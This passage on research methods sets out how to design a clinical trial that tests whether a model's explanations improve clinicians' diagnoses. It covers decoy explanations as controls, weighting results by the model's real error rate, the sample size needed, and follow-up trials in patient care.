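In a decisive trial, clinicians would diagnose patients from recorded data, and each patient's true condition would be known from other evidence. Each clinician would see four kinds of display, each with different cases, and the pairings would rotate among clinicians so that every case appears with every display.

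| Shown with the patient's record | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Shows whether the prediction helps at all |
| The prediction | Provides the comparison for the next two displays |
| The prediction and its explanation | Shows what the explanation adds |
| The prediction and a decoy explanation | Shows how much of that comes from seeing any explanation |

The decoy could be another patient's map for the same prediction, chosen so that clinicians find it about as plausible as the real one. If the decoy helps as much as the real explanation, the benefit doesn't come from the explanation's content. Every clinician should also look at the record again before giving a final answer, so that the benefit of a second look isn't attributed to the explanation.

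The wrong predictions should be the model's own mistakes, both missed cases and false alarms, and the clinicians should not know how many there are. Including some mistakes caused by a known shortcut would be useful, because a faithful explanation is most likely to reveal those. The researchers should use faithfulness tests to choose the explanation method beforehand, rather than select the maps that look best.

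The main results should be two separate comparisons. Let $R$ be the share of correct diagnoses when the model is right and $W$ the share when it is wrong, with the subscript $E$ for prediction plus explanation and $P$ for prediction alone. If the model is wrong for a share $e$ of patients in practice, the overall gain from the explanation is

$$(1-e)(R_E - R_P) + e\,(W_E - W_P)$$

In the example above, $e$ is 0.2 and the persuasive explanation gains 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.15, or nine percentage points. In a trial where half the predictions were wrong, its measured gain would be zero. Researchers can include extra wrong predictions to measure $W$ precisely, but they must then weight the results by the model's real error rate. They should still report $W_E - W_P$ on its own, because a hospital may not accept more missed heart attacks in exchange for a better average.

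Such a trial would have to be much larger than most of those so far. Suppose clinicians correct 20% of the model's mistakes without an explanation and 30% with one. Detecting that difference with the usual 80% power and 5% significance level would take about 290 decisions on wrong predictions for each display, if every decision were independent. The real number would be higher, because decisions by the same clinician or about the same patient tend to be similar. In the AICare study, the participants whose accuracy was analysed made about eight decisions on wrong predictions with the full interface.

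If the explanation passed, a hospital could run the same comparison in patient care by randomly assigning patients to a warning with or without the explanation. For low blood pressure during surgery, the outcome could be the number of minutes each patient spends with low pressure, as in the earlier trial.
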